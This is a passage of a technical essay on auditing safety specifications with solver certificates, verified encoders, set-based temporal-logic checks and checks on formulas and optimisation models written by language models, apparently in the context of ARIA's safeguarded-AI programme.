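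- Add up constraints, each multiplied by a suitable number.
- Round a bound. If a cost must be a whole number and is at least 3.5, it is at least 4.
- Assume one side of a branch, such as λ_2 ≥ 1.
- Merge two branches that together cover every whole number, such as λ_2 ≤ 0 and λ_2 ≥ 1.

Suppose the robot starts at x_0 = 2 and can move only 1 unit per step. In the branch where it visits the charger at step 2 and must reach the goal by step 5, the constraints include x_2 ≤ 0, x_3 − x_2 ≤ 1, x_4 − x_3 ≤ 1 and x_5 − x_4 ≤ 1. Adding these gives x_5 ≤ 3, which contradicts x_5 ≥ 4. The other branches end in similar contradictions. For example, visiting the charger at step 1 would need x_1 ≤ 0, but the robot cannot get below 1 in one step. The merged branches form a certificate that no plan exists, and a checker can verify each line with exact fractions.

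Certificates are practical for some problems but still slow to produce. The open-source solver SCIP gained an exact mode with certificates in version 10. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit, in which the exact mode solved 161 runs, compared with 342 for the ordinary mode, and was around ten times slower. The certificate starts from the problem left after presolving, the solver's initial simplification. Presolving has a separate certificate only for problems with binary variables and whole-number data. According to SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode*, certificates are also incomplete under the default settings until a second program fills in the missing steps. The exact mode handles only linear problems, so it cannot certify anything about the vehicles in Bahari Kordabad and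 colleagues' charging task, whose dynamics are nonlinear.

Szeider's program produces certificates for solvers that do not produce their own. It does not assume that Gurobi's output is correct, so it converts the rounded multipliers to exact fractions and checks each step before recording it. On generated test problems, its certificates were on average 14.4 times smaller than SCIP's. On the standard benchmark, it solved 14 problems that exact SCIP could not, while exact SCIP solved 26 that it could not.

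Certificate size is another obstacle. For one problem in combinatorics, *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports 14 gigabytes of certificates, which took 33 minutes of computing time to check. The solver had split the problem into 38 parts. A certificate for a single sequential run would have exceeded a terabyte, too much for the checker. The certificates prove the result for each part but not that the parts together cover the whole problem, so an auditor would still have to trust that step.

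The programs that check certificates also need to be verified. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) expressed the conditions for a valid certificate as a logical formula and used software to prove it correct. According to Szeider, this work uncovered ambiguities in the certificate format's specification. SCIP's certificates now also have a checker that its developers have formally verified.

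### Proving the encoder correct

A certificate covers only the constraints that the solver received. If the modeller used 1 instead of 14, the certificate for "no solution" is valid, but the conclusion about the robot is false. An auditor therefore has to trust the encoder whenever the claim is that something does not exist.

Such a claim needs the encoding to be right in only one direction. Every trajectory that satisfies the formula must also satisfy the constraints for some choice of the auxiliary variables. An M that is too small breaks this condition, and the small margin that encoders use for strict inequalities can break it too. Suppose a verifier wants to prove "always x ≤ 2" and searches for a run with x_t ≥ 2.02 at some step. Even if it finds none, x could still reach 2.01. The verifier should search for x_t ≥ 2, which may raise a false alarm about a run that only touches 2 but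 won't miss a violation.

A verified encoder, as in *PBLean* (2026), consists of a function that writes the constraints, a theorem that the original problem has no solution if the constraints have none, and a second theorem that combines the first with the solver's certificate. The proof assistant Lean checks both theorems. *End-to-End Verification for Subgraph Solving* (2024) does the same for several graph problems in another proof system. These tools build on proof formats for problems with only 0–1 variables. For such problems, VeriPB rewrites a solver's proof in a more restricted form, and a second, verified program checks the result.

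A verified encoder can also cover every horizon N. With *LeanCSP* (2026), a user can prove a reformulation correct once for a whole family of problems, so one proof could cover a constraint template for all N.

These projects start from graph and constraint problems rather than temporal logic, and the robot's position is a real number instead of a 0–1 variable. A verified STL encoder still looks feasible. The encoding has one rule per operator, so a proof would need one short lemma per rule and a condition on M. A handwritten constraint model has no such list of rules, so each new model would need its own correctness proof.

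### Plans in an uncertain world

A plan that satisfies the formula in the world model may fail in reality. Evaluating the formula on sets of states instead of single states addresses part of this risk. *Fast Constraint Extraction for Corrective Control under STL Specifications* (Besset, Tillet and colleagues, 2026) computes a set that contains every state the system could be in at each time. A predicate is true if every state in the set satisfies it, false if none does, and undetermined otherwise. The logical operators combine these values. For instance, "true or undetermined" is true.

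Suppose every position of the robot may be off by up to 0.5. The plan 1, 0, −1, 1, 3, 5 is still certain to satisfy the formula. The robot may or may not be at the charger at step 1, but it is certainly there at step 2, which is enough. The plan 1, 1, 0, 1, 3, 4 may or may not satisfy the formula, because of two undetermined predicates, the charger at step 2 and the goal at step 5. Besset and colleagues' method finds the predicates responsible in milliseconds, even when hundreds are undetermined, and uses a linear program to find the smallest correction to the controls that makes them determined. It handles nested "always" and "eventually" but not "until" in general.

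A verdict of "true" covers every behaviour within the assumed error, but it comes without a solver certificate, so the auditor has to trust the error bound and the program that computes the sets. The sets grow over long horizons, and the verdict is more often undetermined.

An auditor cannot tell from the formula that the error bound is wrong. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme therefore calls for monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues defend relying on a model by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

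### Formulas written by language models

The plan check and the certificate both take the formula as given, and increasingly a language model will have written it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts per model at each requirement. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Depending on the model, at least one of the five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

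Even 83% is low for a specification with many parts. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 15 formulas are right is at most 6%. The most common error, in 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true on a run that violated the requirement.

One such requirement was that an operator may override a setting manually except under two special conditions, e and h. GPT 5-mini wrote

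G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that automatic selection is on and p that the override is permitted. If e holds, the left side of the arrow is false and the formula demands nothing. The override can then be permitted throughout the forbidden period. Only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were right, and four of the six models got it wrong all five times.

The researchers judged the meaning of all 450 formulas by hand, using their own translations as a guide. Engineers who do not know temporal logic cannot do that.

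A program can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, so it can group several translations by meaning and, where two differ, produce a run that satisfies only one of them. The person who wrote the requirement then only has to decide whether that run should be allowed. The study instead compared formulas by their written form, and GPT 5.2 appeared to be the least consistent model partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways. Comparing translations does not reveal a mistake they all share, as may have happened with the override.

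Language models also write optimisation models from English, but the best-documented checks from 2026 concern a later step, in which an AI agent rewrites an existing model. In *RPX*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong rewrite can look like a success, because a missing constraint often makes the problem easier to solve. Their checker requires a certificate proving that every solution of either model converts into a solution of the other that is at least as good. It accepted an AI-written version of all 240 problems in a standard benchmark, typically in about 0.3 seconds, and rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates in a separate test. Since the team prepared the certificates for versions it had already selected, the 240 successes do not show how often the agent makes mistakes.

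The guarantee also lets the new model drop solutions that are never the best. If somebody later adds a constraint, one of the dropped solutions may be the only one that meets it, so a safety specification that engineers will combine with others needs a stricter guarantee. In *FLARE* (2026), language models instead prove in Lean that one model is, or is not, a reformulation of another. Both approaches check the new model against the original, and no proof can show that the original captures what its author wanted.

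### What remains for people to audit

Ammann's thesis concludes from progress in automated proof that, as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people should spend their effort there. ARIA wants tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Its February 2025 call for proposals already asked for software that checks several kinds of certificate, including those for the branching search of mixed-integer solvers, and for interfaces that let people review sample trajectories.

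The argument is right that a solver's plans and proofs need no trust once somebody has checked them, but an auditor still has to trust other software. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes verified checkers that AI agents wrote, with 44,653 lines of proof code and 87,245 lines of verified Rust. An auditor need not trust the agents' own tests and reports, but must still trust, among other things, the programs that read the input, the core of the proof assistant and the compilers. Ammann also notes that whoever receives a proof needs a reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. If the specification is a formula, this includes evidence that the certified constraints came from that formula.

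Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing specifications from Level 0 to Level 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. At Level 5, AI systems write a specification in parts and people audit every part. This ranks above handwritten specifications for a few limited properties (Level 3) and below handwritten ones that cover safety comprehensively (Level 6). Temporal logic suits this approach because formulas combine easily and each part has its own meaning. But an audit of the parts can miss errors in how they fit together, like the two driving rules that different events could satisfy, so somebody also has to test the whole specification.

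An operations researcher could object that people can audit a constraint model too. Modelling languages let the author name and document each constraint, and the Python library *pyoptexplain* (2026) helps analyse and explain optimisation models. SCIP 10 can search for a small set of conflicting constraints in which removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. For one branch of the slow robot example above, that set would be the charger visit at step 2, three speed limits and the goal at step 5. An engineer can understand this at once if the constraints have good names. For a budget, the constraint is the shortest exact statement of the requirement, and it needs no encoder.

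The objection is weaker for requirements about order and deadlines. Names do not affect what the solver does, so a constraint called "goal_deadline" with M = 1 looks well documented but is still wrong. An auditor of a handwritten model has to check every M, bound and auxiliary variable, none of which appears in the temporal-logic formula.

Modellers can remove most of these details as well. They can write "if λ_2 = 1, then x_2 ≤ 0", as in generalized disjunctive programming, and let software choose M. This high-level model then serves the same purpose as the formula. A small program can check plans against it, and a checker like that of Bai and colleagues can compare it with the version the solver receives. Auditing therefore becomes easier when the requirement is stated separately from its encoding, and temporal logic is one of several languages that allow this. Its particular advantage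 for an auditor is that software can compare two formulas, or search for a surprising run, at every horizon at once, which is impossible in general for constraint templates.
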